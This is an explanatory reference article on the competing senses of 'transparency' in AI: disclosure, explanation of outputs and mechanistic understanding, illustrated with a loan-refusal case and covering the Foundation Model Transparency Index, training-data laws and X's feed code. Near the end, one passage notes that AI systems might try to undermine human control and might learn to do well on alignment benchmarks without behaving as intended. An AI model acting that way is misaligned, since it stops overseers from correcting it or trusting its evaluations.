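# Conflicting senses of "transparency" in AI research and policy

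## What can be opaque about an AI system

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), transparency means being open to view, but people attribute it to different things. A company is transparent if it tells outsiders how it built a system. A decision is transparent if the person it affects can learn the reasons for it. Engineers call a model transparent if they can follow its internal calculation. An AI system can be opaque in one of these ways and open in another.

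Some reference works distinguish these uses, at least partly. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, defines "institutional transparency" as the degree to which organisations publicly disclose information. It separately defines "interpretability" as the degree to which humans can understand a model's inner workings. The interpretability entry still combines two things, because it treats knowing why a model gave a particular output as part of understanding its inner workings. A person can have a usable reason for one output while knowing almost nothing about the calculation that produced it.

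### Written programs and trained models

A conventional program is a list of instructions that somebody wrote. To screen loan applications for a bank, for example, a programmer could write three rules: refuse anyone with a very short credit history and at least one bad account; refuse anyone with four or more bad accounts; refuse anyone with a recent missed payment and a high share of accounts in arrears. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives rules much like these as an example of a credit model whose refusals can each be justified in a single line. A bank employee can find the rule responsible for a refusal, and a programmer can remove it if it is a bad one.

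Most of the AI systems now under debate use neural networks, which are developed differently. The developers write a training procedure, which is code that specifies the general form of the calculation, a measure of error, and a method for reducing that error. They then run it on examples, which for the bank would be past loans, each with a record of whether the borrower repaid. The network starts with more or less arbitrary numbers and uses them to make a prediction about a loan. The procedure adjusts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this until the predictions are good enough to use. Nobody decides how heavily a missed payment should count against a long spell in the same job. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that the company's staff design the rules of training, "but not the specific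 behaviors that emerge".

The numbers that training adjusts are the weights. A network consists of layers of simple units, and each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results with a constant, and passes on the total, in many designs after replacing a negative total with zero. For a unit with three inputs:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b)

Suppose the inputs are an applicant's debt as a fraction of income, the number of missed payments, and years in the current job, and that training has set the weights to 1.5, 0.7 and −0.4 and the constant to −0.5. An applicant with a debt ratio of 0.6, two missed payments and three years in the job gives 0.9 + 1.4 − 1.2 − 0.5, or 0.6. Another applicant, with a ratio of 0.2, no missed payments and five years in the job, gives −2.2, so the unit outputs zero. The results, 0.6 and 0, are activations, the intermediate numbers that the network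 computes while processing one input. The activations change from one applicant to the next, while the weights stay the same. The constant *b* is technically a "bias", and "parameters" covers both weights and biases, but most people call them all "weights". *Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing body of work that steers language models while they run, by adding to their activations or updating their weights.

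One unit of this kind is easy to read. Networks are harder to read as they get larger, and in later layers, where the inputs are other units' activations and no longer correspond to anything on the application form. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network consists of millions of weights. They could inspect every weight and compute any activation, but they could not say how the network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing at the numbers.

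Lillicrap and Kording's diagnosis depends on whether a short description exists. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for the board game Go, so a network that plays Go well has to store what it needs in a much longer form. Lillicrap and Kording left open the possibility that someone will find a compact way to describe trained networks. Researchers have made progress since 2019, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the inner workings of models "remain poorly understood".

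A model learned from data can still be readable. Rudin prints one that an algorithm found in criminal records from Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years, and it fits in four lines about age, sex and past offences. A neural network can also be readable, even though it consists of weights. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) confirmed a report by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, can write the weights of a small network without training it. One such network plays the computer game Breakout. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, and two language models, working separately, translated it back into ordinary code that chose the same move in all 49,189 game positions tested.

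So some networks now have rules that were written rather than learned, but the method has narrow limits. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for networks that recognise handwritten digits, the networks were right about 50% of the time. A trained network of the same shape scored 97%, and a crude comparison with the average image of each digit scored 82%. Breakout can be played with a short recipe (work out where the ball will land, move the paddle there), but nobody knows one for recognising handwriting. This fits Lillicrap and Kording's diagnosis rather well. Training matters to opacity because people resort to it for tasks whose rules they cannot write down.

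### A lender and a refused applicant

Unreadable models may not be better at credit scoring. Rudin recounts a 2018 competition on predicting credit default in which readable models did as well as unreadable ones. But suppose a bank still buys a neural network from a specialist supplier, uses it to score applications, and refuses a woman a loan.

The European Union's AI Act has names for the two companies. In the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, a provider is a party that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is a party that uses an AI system under its own authority, private use excepted. Here the supplier is the provider and the bank is the deployer; a bank that built its own network and used it under its own name would be both. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital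 Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that the amendments of July 2026 left both definitions alone. (Scoring the creditworthiness of individuals is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, as the trade federation Leaseurope notes, though legislators have put off the duties that come with that status from August 2026 to December 2027.)

Some questions are about what the bank and its supplier did. Somebody might ask whose past loans the supplier trained the network on, whether anyone tested if it refuses some groups more than others, what happened to the results, and whether a member of staff looks at refusals before they go out. People at each company can answer fully for their own part, from memory and from files, without mentioning the network's weights, though the bank may not know what is in the training data. The answers would mainly interest regulators, courts, journalists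 and other banks thinking of buying the same product.

The woman herself is more likely to ask why the bank refused her. She wants to know what counted against her, whether it was a mistake, and what she could change. The bank owes her the answer, since she has never dealt with the supplier, and the answer concerns one application. It might be like one Rudin quotes, that she would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. The bank can test this answer without looking inside the network, by entering the application again with the debt reduced and seeing whether the result changes. Several such answers can be true at once. Rudin describes an applicant who could have qualified either by cutting debts and building up savings or by finding a better-paid job, and points out that the lender does not know which would be easier for her.

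The computation the network performs can be opaque. This computation determines how the network would score any application, including ones nobody has submitted. For example, a group of units might combine postcode, employer and length of tenancy into a proxy for ethnicity, and might affect the score only for applicants under thirty. The bank's managers cannot look this up, and neither can the supplier's engineers, who wrote the training procedure but not the rules the network follows. Finding out requires experiments on the network, with access to its weights and activations, and the people able to follow the results are mostly other specialists. There may currently be nobody who can fully describe the computation.

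If the supplier publishes the network's weights for anyone to download, the model has open weights. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, describes this as making the trained parameters available for people to run locally. (Open-weight models are not always open source, a term that usually also covers the code and training data, among other things.) The researcher now has much of what they need to run experiments. The refused applicant has only a file of numbers that doesn't explain the refusal, and the regulator still lacks the information they requested about tests and training data.

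### Four questions for telling the senses apart

The loan case suggests four questions for sorting any claim that something about AI is transparent: who learns something, about what, from whom, and how could anyone check it? These questions are this reference's own and are not established in the literature. They help show when a writer has changed the meaning of "transparency" from one sentence to the next, because the answer to at least one of them will nearly always change too. For the lender, the answers are as follows.

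| | What the bank and its supplier did | Why the bank refused this applicant | What computation the network performs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns something? | Regulators, courts, the press, other customers | The applicant, or someone acting for her | Researchers, engineers, specialist auditors |
| About what? | Choices and conduct: data, tests, staff procedures | One output | How the network turns any application into a score |
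| From whom? | The two companies, each for its own part | The bank, perhaps using a tool from the supplier | Whoever has experimented on the network |
| How could anyone check it? | Inspect records, question staff, repeat the tests | Alter the application and see whether the result changes as stated | Alter weights or activations and see whether the output changes as predicted |

The bottom row matters most in practice. If a bank's statement about its training data is false, an auditor with the files could show it, but those files would not help anyone find out whether a group of units in the network tracks ethnicity. A researcher could in principle work out exactly how the network computes a score and still not know whether the supplier had the right to use the loan records used to train it.

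### Two meanings of "black box"

People usually call an opaque system a "black box", a term no more precise than "transparency". Rudin observes that it covers both functions too complicated for any human to understand and proprietary functions, which their owners keep secret. Deep neural networks tend to be black boxes because they are complicated. Rudin's example of a secret model is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will offend again. It draws on more than 130 factors, but experts designed it by hand, and its documentation suggests to Rudin that people could understand the model if the company released it.

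When a complicated model is public, people at least know its input variables and the form of its calculation, and they can start analysing its parts. When a simple model is secret, outsiders may not even be able to run it. A court can order a company to hand over a secret formula, and if the formula is simple, experts can then read it. The same order served on the bank's supplier would produce millions of weights. Some models are both secret and complicated. Rudin thinks companies that want to protect their products have an incentive to make secret models complicated, because competitors could easily reconstruct a simple one from its outputs.

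Rudin's distinction is about what hides a function from view. It does not reach the conduct of the people around the function. A bank could publish a four-line scoring rule that any applicant can follow and still conceal that it never tested the rule, or that staff override it for friends. Researchers have also drawn finer lines within the complicated kind, Zachary Lipton's taxonomy being a common starting point, and laws put the one word to several uses. Three terms are enough to keep the main senses apart, with "transparency" left to stand for the disputed word itself:

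- Disclosure is an organisation making information about its AI system, or about its own conduct, available to some audience.
- An explanation of outputs is an account, addressed to a person, of why a system gave a particular output.
- Mechanistic understanding is knowledge, tested by intervening on a model's internals, of the computation that produces its behaviour.

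## How researchers have classified transparency

Machine learning researchers often call a model interpretable without defining the word. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) sorted the possible meanings into two groups. The first, which Lipton calls transparency, concerns the question "how does the model work?" The second concerns "what else can the model tell me?" and covers post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training. A post-hoc explanation can be useful even if it leaves out how the model calculates. Lipton thinks people are interpretable only in this second way, since they may reach a decision by one process and explain it by another.

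Lipton then divides transparency into three levels:

- Simulatability applies to the whole model. A person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation needed for a prediction.
- Decomposability applies to the parts. Every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
- Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure. Researchers can prove things about it, for example that training a linear model (one that adds up weighted inputs) will converge to a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet.

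Lipton argues that a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network, although people tend to assume that trees are readable and networks are not. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150, that ends in a prediction. If every path through a full tree has 20 questions, the tree has 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, questions in total, which is too many for anyone to keep in mind. A network with ten inputs, five units in a middle layer and one output unit has only 61 weights and constants (50 + 5 + 5 + 1).

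Lipton notes, however, that simulatability could refer either to the size of a model or to the work needed for one prediction. The tree does better by the second measure, with 20 questions to answer against 55 multiplications. It is probably more decomposable too, because each question has a plain meaning and the network's middle units may not. The network does better only on size, but that is enough to show that trees are not inherently transparent.

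Decomposability also has a weakness, because the weights in a linear model, which seem to show the strength of each association, depend on which other inputs the model has. In Lipton's example, vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the inputs also record old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Someone could explain every part of such a model in plain words and still be wrong about what vaccination does.

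### Sources and levels of opacity

Lipton assumes that the person trying to understand a model has access to it and the skill to study it, but Burrell (2016), in *How the machine 'thinks'*, does not. Looking at systems such as spam filters, search engines and credit scoring, Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity: intentional secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and an opacity that comes from the characteristics and scale of machine-learning algorithms. All three could affect the woman whom the bank refused a loan. The supplier may keep the network's weights secret, she probably could not read them if it published them, and an engineer she hired might still be unable to work out from them why she was refused.

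In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel concentrates on what remains opaque to skilled people with full access, setting aside secrecy and technical illiteracy. The paper describes three forms of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, and structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out. Run transparency is knowing how the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and input data.

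Creel's examples come mostly from science. Climate modellers can lose functional transparency by adding "kludges", patches that make a program work but have no theoretical justification, until the program no longer runs the algorithm they think it does. Structural opacity hid errors in cosmology software until scientists on the Dark Energy Survey implemented one model in two standard packages and compared the results. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and nobody would find that fault by reading the code, because it occurs only during a particular run.

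According to Creel, a system can have any one of these forms without the others. With a small neural network, an engineer can trace the response of every unit to an image and predict the classification, and still not know why the network classified it correctly or how much each unit contributed. Creel therefore finds simulatability too weak if it means following the path from one input to one output. A program might have a single path that anyone could trace, the one that immediately produces an error message, and be baffling everywhere else. (Lipton's wording leaves open whether a person must be able to follow one path or all of them.)

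Creel and Lipton also classify two tools differently. LIME fits a simple linear model to an opaque model's behaviour around a single input. Lipton classes it as a post-hoc explanation, in contrast to transparency. Creel counts it as a gain in functional transparency for that one decision, while acknowledging that the original system never builds the linear model. The second tool, a Google visualisation method, generates images of what a network has learned to detect. Its images of dumbbells included arms, apparently because the training photographs rarely showed a dumbbell alone. Lipton treats visualisation as post-hoc too, but Creel says it increases run transparency because it exposed a feature of the training data. They agree on what both tools do, but a company's claim that LIME makes its product more transparent would be correct only under Creel's definition.

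*Four Facets of AI Transparency* (Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2023) returns to the forms of opacity that Creel left out. Its facets are explanation, mediation, literacy and a legal trade-off, which map fairly closely onto Burrell's forms. Explanation and mediation both respond to Burrell's third form. Explanation covers the technical methods for making a model's workings understandable, and mediation covers the words, symbols and pictures used to convey the result. Larsson and colleagues separate the two because people can be given information without understanding it. Cookie banners, for example, tell people about data collection, but several studies indicate that most consumers do not understand such notices.

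Literacy extends Burrell's second form from coding skill to whatever a given audience needs, whether citizens, auditors or legislators. Larsson and colleagues worry that policies promoting literacy may shift the work of scrutiny onto individual users. The legal trade-off corresponds to secrecy, some of which they consider legitimate because firms have trade secrets, full publicity can help people game a system, and training data may contain personal information. One compromise is to let an oversight body examine the system in confidence.

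Calling literacy a facet of AI transparency is odd because teaching the applicant statistics would not change the bank's network. Greif identifies the underlying ambiguity in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*: writers use "transparency" and "opacity" both for properties of AI systems and for the situation of people trying to know something about them. Even Lipton's simulatability is partly about people, because it depends on how long a person can reasonably spend working through a model's calculations.

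### Seven definitions in use

These taxonomies are their authors' proposals. Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, surveyed what other writers meant by the word. Lipton was one of the co-authors. They tabulated seven definitions, each from a different perspective:

- Public policy: disclosing any meaningful information about consumer data in comprehensible language.
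- Data collection: disclosing collection methods and privacy policies in a way consumers can understand.
- Data processing: disclosing comprehensibly how an organisation processes, stores and uses consumer data.
- Reproducibility: disclosing the important information someone would need to reproduce a system's performance.
- Intelligibility: disclosing what a system can and cannot do, in terms its stakeholders can understand.
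- Interpretability: giving an explanation that aids understanding of how the system functions.
- Fairness: disclosing how a system represents and treats different groups, to ensure equity among them.

Six of the seven are kinds of disclosure. Only the definition for interpretability resembles what Lipton called transparency seven years earlier, and it is broad enough to also include post-hoc explanations. None of the seven is specifically about the reason for a single decision, although the survey discusses methods for giving such reasons at some length.

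Mei and colleagues also use "disclosure" more broadly than usual, to cover both "human disclosure", in which people provide information about a system, and "system disclosure", in which the system outputs that information, for instance as a generated rationale for a decision. The two need different checks, because checking a company's files can reveal a false statement by its staff but cannot establish whether a generated rationale matches the computation behind the decision.

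### Two meanings of "algorithmic transparency"

Lipton uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean that researchers can prove properties of the training procedure. In government, the term usually means that a public body tells citizens which algorithms it uses. Aula and Erkkilä (2024) found in *AI and transparency* that most policies under this name had involved public descriptions of the algorithms used in decision-making. French public bodies are expected to publish such descriptions, and Amsterdam and Helsinki set up registers voluntarily. The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard gives public organisations a common format for reporting what a tool does and why they use it.

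Either kind can exist without the other. A city could list a neural network in its register and clearly explain the network's purpose, even though nobody can prove that its training would converge to a unique solution. Citizens would at least know that there is something to challenge. A bank could secretly score its customers with a linear model whose training procedure mathematicians understand completely, but the proof would not help customers who do not know that the model exists.

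Creel gives "algorithmic transparency" another meaning by using it as a synonym for functional transparency. A machine-learning system involves at least two algorithms, the one that guides training and the decision procedure that training produces. Lipton uses the term for the first, while Creel means functional transparency to cover both. The bank's supplier could therefore publish its training code and claim algorithmic transparency without making it any clearer how the scores are calculated.

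### Tools that users do not notice

In design and the philosophy of technology, a transparent tool is one that its user does not notice. A skilled carpenter, for example, attends to the nail and not the hammer. Andrada, Clowes and Smart, in *Varieties of Transparency* (2022), call this "transparency-in-use", or seeing through a technology, and contrast it with "reflective transparency", or seeing into it. They quote Turilli and Floridi, who wrote in 2009 that computer scientists are more likely to call a process transparent when it is invisible to the user.

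This is nearly, though not strictly, the opposite of inspection, because it requires people to attend to something other than the system. Andrada and colleagues cite Michael Wheeler's point that each can occur without the other: an engineer may understand exactly how a broken device works and still be unable to use it fluently, and a device that works smoothly may be impossible to understand. Their example of the second case is Facebook's ranking algorithm. People interact with their friends through it without noticing it, and can see very little of how it chooses which posts to show them.

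A system can also offer both kinds of transparency at different times. A driver needs a navigation app that does not demand attention on the road, but when planning the journey at home, the driver may want to know why the app prefers a certain route. So a designer who promises a "transparent" assistant could mean that users will be able to examine what it does or that they will forget it is there. Making the assistant easier to forget may make people less likely to examine it.

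Andrada and colleagues divide reflective transparency further into three types. Information transparency covers facts about a system, such as its algorithms and training data. Material transparency covers its physical side, including energy use and the labour and minerals behind the hardware. Transformational transparency covers a system's effects on its users, such as what constant reliance on satellite navigation does to their ability to find their way. A developer might publish everything it knows about its app and still be unable to describe these effects, because identifying them requires studies of people.

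### "Interpretability" and "explainability"

The disagreement remains when researchers replace "transparency" with a more technical word. Lipton divides interpretability into transparency and post-hoc explanation. Mei and colleagues reverse this relation in their table, which lists interpretability as one of seven meanings of transparency. Larsson and colleagues treat explainability as one facet of transparency, but they also report that writers commonly use "transparent" and "interpretable" for models that are "inherently explainable" rather than for those that need a post-hoc method.

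Whether a model can be "explainable but not interpretable" depends on whose definitions are used. Rudin reserves "interpretable" for models that people can read directly, so for her the phrase describes a black box with a post-hoc explanation attached. In Lipton's terms the phrase is close to a contradiction, because a post-hoc explanation is one way to make a model interpretable. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* ties interpretability to a model's inner workings, which would exclude many post-hoc explanations. Aula and Erkkilä conclude that researchers have no consensus on what either word means or on how to measure whether a technique has achieved it. Without an agreed measure, two teams can both report improving interpretability when they have improved different things.

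### Where the categories fall

The table matches the categories to the three senses of transparency, though some placements are approximate. Burrell's categories are forms of opacity, so each appears under the kind of transparency it blocks. Lipton's first two levels come closest to mechanistic understanding, although he does not require testing that understanding by changing the model's internals.

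| | Disclosure | Explanation of outputs | Mechanistic understanding | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | | Post-hoc explanation | Simulatability; decomposability | Algorithmic transparency |
| Burrell | Secrecy | Characteristics and scale of machine learning (in part) | Characteristics and scale of machine learning | Technical illiteracy |
| Creel | Run transparency (origin of the data) | Functional transparency (for one decision) | Functional transparency; structural transparency | Run transparency (hardware faults) |
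| Larsson and colleagues | Legal trade-off | Explanation | Explanation (of a whole model) | Mediation; literacy |
| Mei and colleagues | Public policy; data collection; data processing; reproducibility; intelligibility; fairness | Interpretability (in part) | Interpretability (in part) | |
| Andrada and colleagues | Information transparency; material transparency | | Information transparency (in part) | Transformational transparency; transparency-in-use |

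Most entries in the last column concern what people can understand, how information reaches them, and how using a system feels to them or changes them. The exceptions are Lipton's proofs about training and Creel's hardware faults. Several categories fall under two columns, usually because their authors did not separate the reason for one output from the workings of the whole model.

### Whether to keep an umbrella term

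Mei and colleagues argue that "transparency" has too many meanings to state a policy aim or direct research by itself. Policymakers make vague demands, and engineers respond with methods that may not address the original concern. Their main example is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires "meaningful information" but has left legal scholars and engineers guessing what that means. Similarly, if a regulator told the bank only to be more transparent, the bank could publish a description of its supplier's training data, and the refused applicant would still not know why she did not get the loan.

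The same paper concedes that a broad word can help unite separate research communities around general goals. Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, go further and call for a multidisciplinary understanding of the term that could help govern AI. One practical argument for a shared word is that the four facets depend on one another. An engineer could produce an accurate explanation that appears garbled on the bank's website, or that the bank's lawyers refuse to release. A shared word gives these people a reason to attend the same conference, where they could notice the problem.

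Aula and Erkkilä's history also suggests a political reason to keep the term broad. Demands for openness in government go back at least to a Swedish law of 1766 on public access to state information, and they concerned democratic control long before anyone applied them to software. If "transparency" came to mean only the interpretability of models, discussions of it might leave out procurement contracts and corporate ownership. But a broad meaning also has a political drawback, because companies can appeal to transparent markets to resist the regulation that citizens demand in the name of openness.

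These are good reasons to keep the word as the name of a field, but they do not justify leaving it undefined in a legal duty or a claim about a product, where somebody eventually has to decide whether a bank or a developer has complied. Mei and colleagues do not propose abandoning the word either. Their own ideal of transparency is information that is honest, suited to its audience and relevant to what users experience, and they want conferences to ask authors which meaning they intend. Their survey establishes that the meanings differ, but it is harder to say how much harm the ambiguity does, because the survey does not measure how often a project or a policy has failed for that reason.

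## Disclosure by the organisations that build and use AI

In the loan case, disclosure meant the bank and its supplier told outsiders what they had done, and an auditor could check their statements against the files. How much outsiders learn from disclosure depends on what an organisation reports and who can see it.

### What organisations disclose

Much of today's disclosure follows two proposals by researchers. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, in which a dataset's creators explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected it and what it is suitable for. A year later Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that give a trained model's intended uses and its test results, including results for different groups of people. Developers of large language models now publish system cards, which report a model's tests, limits and safeguards.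 A developer can fill in any of these documents thoroughly or leave the awkward parts vague.

A developer can also disclose some things and withhold others. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable models with open weights, none of which came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Developers can provide this information, as a Swiss public consortium did when it released the weights, data and training code of a national model. A company can publish a test score but withhold the test questions. Safety procedures, such as the level of risk at which a developer would hold a model back, are another separate disclosure. Most incidents happen after release, so a system card published on launch day cannot include them.

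The simplest disclosure is that AI is in use at all. The deployer often has to make it, since a refused loan applicant may not know that a neural network scored her. Most Australian federal agencies must publish a statement about their use of AI. Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, looked for these statements in November 2025 and found 101, while another 72 agencies had none. All 101 mention compliance with regulations, but only 41% define AI. If a statement neither defines AI nor mentions, say, a formula for flagging fraud, a reader cannot tell whether the agency has no such formula or does not count it as AI.

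### The public, regulators and chosen evaluators

A company can disclose the same information publicly, to a regulator in confidence, or to an evaluator it has chosen. Publishing the information lets anyone check it, but competitors and attackers can read it too, so companies tend to publish less than they would show in private. Depending on the statute, a regulator may be able to demand documents and punish false statements, but it often cannot pass on what it learns. An evaluator chosen by the company sees only what the company agrees to show.

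Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information about the company's safety work could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic has therefore started to give METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced models, access similar to an employee's, and METR publishes the results of its assessments. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) objects to a wider shift towards private disclosure in voluntary commitments and recent laws, arguing that it cannot create the trust and accountability that public disclosure can.

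Public disclosure and disclosure to an outside evaluator can't replace each other. METR can examine files that no company would put online, but a researcher who disagrees with METR's reading can't check it without seeing the files. A company that calls itself transparent because it has opened its files to an evaluator should at least say who saw them.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

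Researchers at Stanford and other universities have measured public disclosure since 2023 through the Foundation Model Transparency Index. (Foundation models are large, general-purpose models that people adapt to many uses.) For the third and most recent edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators:

- 34 concern the resources used to build a model, such as the main sources of licensed data and the energy used in training.
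- 30 concern the model and its release, such as whether the developer tested its risks beforehand and published the results at release.
- 36 concern what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model and whether the developer discloses major security incidents.

Each indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it, and an example of an adequate disclosure. A company gets one point for each indicator it satisfies, up to a maximum of 100. Seven of the companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers gathered the information for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. The researchers then discussed their findings with the companies.

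The average score on the index was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest the index has recorded, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models. They tended to publish test results, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures how much effort a company puts into answering.

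The average in 2024 was 58, but the fall is hard to interpret because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed the indicators, made several of them stricter, and scored four companies for the first time. Still, some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

None of the 100 indicators is about knowing what a model computes, though three come close. A company gets one point for describing its model's architecture in detail, but the architecture is the general layout that engineers choose before training. It gets another for open weights, which give outsiders the model's numbers but don't explain what they do. It gets a third for showing users the model's "intermediate tokens", its written reasoning, which may not match the computation behind the answer.

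A company could therefore score 100 even if nobody, including its own engineers, understands its model. A company that worked out exactly how its model does arithmetic would get no points for publishing the finding. This is reasonable for an index that Wan and colleagues designed to measure companies, but it means that IBM's score of 95 shows only that IBM discloses a lot about its work.

### Gaps in the rules on training data

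Some laws deal specifically with training data, including California's requirement that developers post a summary of the datasets they used. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that such rules fall short in three ways.

They describe a "specification gap" between the purpose of a rule and the information it makes companies disclose. The California law, for example, requires a developer to say whether its datasets include personal information. A "yes" is little help to a woman who wants to know whether the developer used her posts on a medical forum. She would need what Shen and colleagues call membership access, the ability to submit a document and find out whether it is in the training data. Membership access provides much less than access to the whole dataset, but more than any summary.

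The enforcement gap is the gap between what a rule requires companies to disclose and the means of making sure that they tell the truth. If a developer states that people consented to the use of their data, or that it paid data labellers a certain wage, nobody can check the statement by questioning the model. Shen and colleagues point out that a worker or supplier who knows the statement is false may even have to prompt the investigation. Claims about what the training data contains are also hard to check, since a model can memorise a text without reproducing it on request. A novelist who fails to get her book out of a model has therefore not shown that it was missing from the training data.

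The third is the impact gap, where companies disclose the required information but neither their practices nor the public's understanding improves. Shen and colleagues cite Ben-Shahar and Schneider, who argued that most people neither understand the many mandatory disclosures they receive nor find them useful. For example, government policy requires the Australian statements to use plain language, but Pan and colleagues found that reading a typical one requires at least a college education.

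More detailed summaries would narrow the specification gap, but Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, doubts that they would do much for accountability. OpenAI's summary under the California law lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. Orr's main complaint is that knowing what a dataset contains does not explain why it was included. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all run crawlers, programs that collect web pages for training, and outsiders do not know how these crawlers prioritise pages. Their priorities can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. Someone with a complete inventory of the data could see that imbalance, but not whether anyone had intended it or considered an alternative.

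Orr also argues that developers improvise when they build datasets, then document the work as though they had followed a plan. If so, even the company may no longer know some of the reasons for its choices. But companies do know the rules their crawlers follow, and could publish them now.

### What an organisation cannot disclose

Most of the missing information discussed so far is in someone's files. The central limit on disclosure, however, is that developers do not fully know what their models compute. Even a developer that honestly reports everything it knows cannot fully explain how its model works.

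A company can tell people only what it knows about its model, but it can give them more than that to study. If it publishes the weights, it has in a sense withheld nothing, because the weights determine what the model computes. But anyone who downloads them still has to work out how the model works, just as the developer does. If outside researchers succeed, the public learns how it works from their experiments, and the company has only supplied the weights.

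The other premise is a matter of degree, since developers understand some parts of some models and may come to understand more. But the conclusion requires only that some of the computation remains unknown. This weaker claim is supported by OpenAI's account of training, in which staff set the rules but do not specify the resulting behaviour.

Organisations can also inform readers by disclosing what they do not know. Suppose the bank's supplier writes that it has not determined whether the network uses postcode as a proxy for ethnicity. The bank would then know to test for this, and a regulator might forbid the product until someone does. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes a similar uncertainty about the most advanced systems. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results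 on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as intended, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the model to do well on the benchmarks. A developer that published this warning with its scores would inform readers better than one that published only the scores.

The reply is right that such admissions are valuable, but it does not refute the conclusion, because a regulator who learns that nobody understands a model still does not understand it. Every large developer could truthfully say "We do not fully understand our models", so that statement will not help a bank choose between two suppliers. A more specific admission would help more, but companies have little reason to make one. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the questions used to test its model. Judging by the indicator's wording, a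 company that admitted it had never measured the overlap would score no better than one that said nothing. A supplier also cannot warn anyone about an issue it has never considered, such as postcodes.

### X's recommendation code

The social network X has more than once published the code that chooses posts for its users' feeds. The first release was in 2023, when X was still called Twitter. Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* described that release as highly redacted and incomplete, though the published parts seemed authentic. A former Twitter executive told Fortune (2023) that releasing the code without the training data was dishonest, because one means little without the other.

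That judgment seems too harsh for a system with so many hand-written parts. *X just open-sourced its algorithm again*, a newsletter's guide to the code, recalls hundreds of hand-engineered features and a leaked file of scores for different reactions. A user's report counted for about −369, and a reply that the post's author engaged with counted for +75. Anyone can understand those numbers and argue that they should be different.

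In January 2026 X's owner, Elon Musk, promised to publish all the code that determines which posts and advertisements X recommends, and to publish it again every four weeks with notes for developers. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reported that X released the complete source code for its "For You" feed later that month. It also reported that X had by then replaced its manual rules with a model based on xAI's Grok. The model is a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models. The newsletter's guide to an update released on 15 May describes one such model with a few pieces of ordinary code around it.

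The 2026 code appears more complete than the 2023 code, but it probably reveals less about why one post ranks above another. A preference that a programmer might once have written as a number in a file is now somewhere in the trained weights. Musk promised code and notes, and it is unclear whether X has also released the weights that run its live feed. Without the weights, researchers can study what information goes into the model and what the surrounding code does with the results. Access to the weights would also let them invent posts, change one detail at a time and see how the scores respond, or begin experiments on the model's internals.

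The former executive's complaint applies more strongly to this newer system, which learned most of its behaviour from data. But releasing the data and weights as well would not explain what the model computes. If a politician asked whether the feed favours the other party, X's engineers would have to run experiments to find out, just as outsiders would.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

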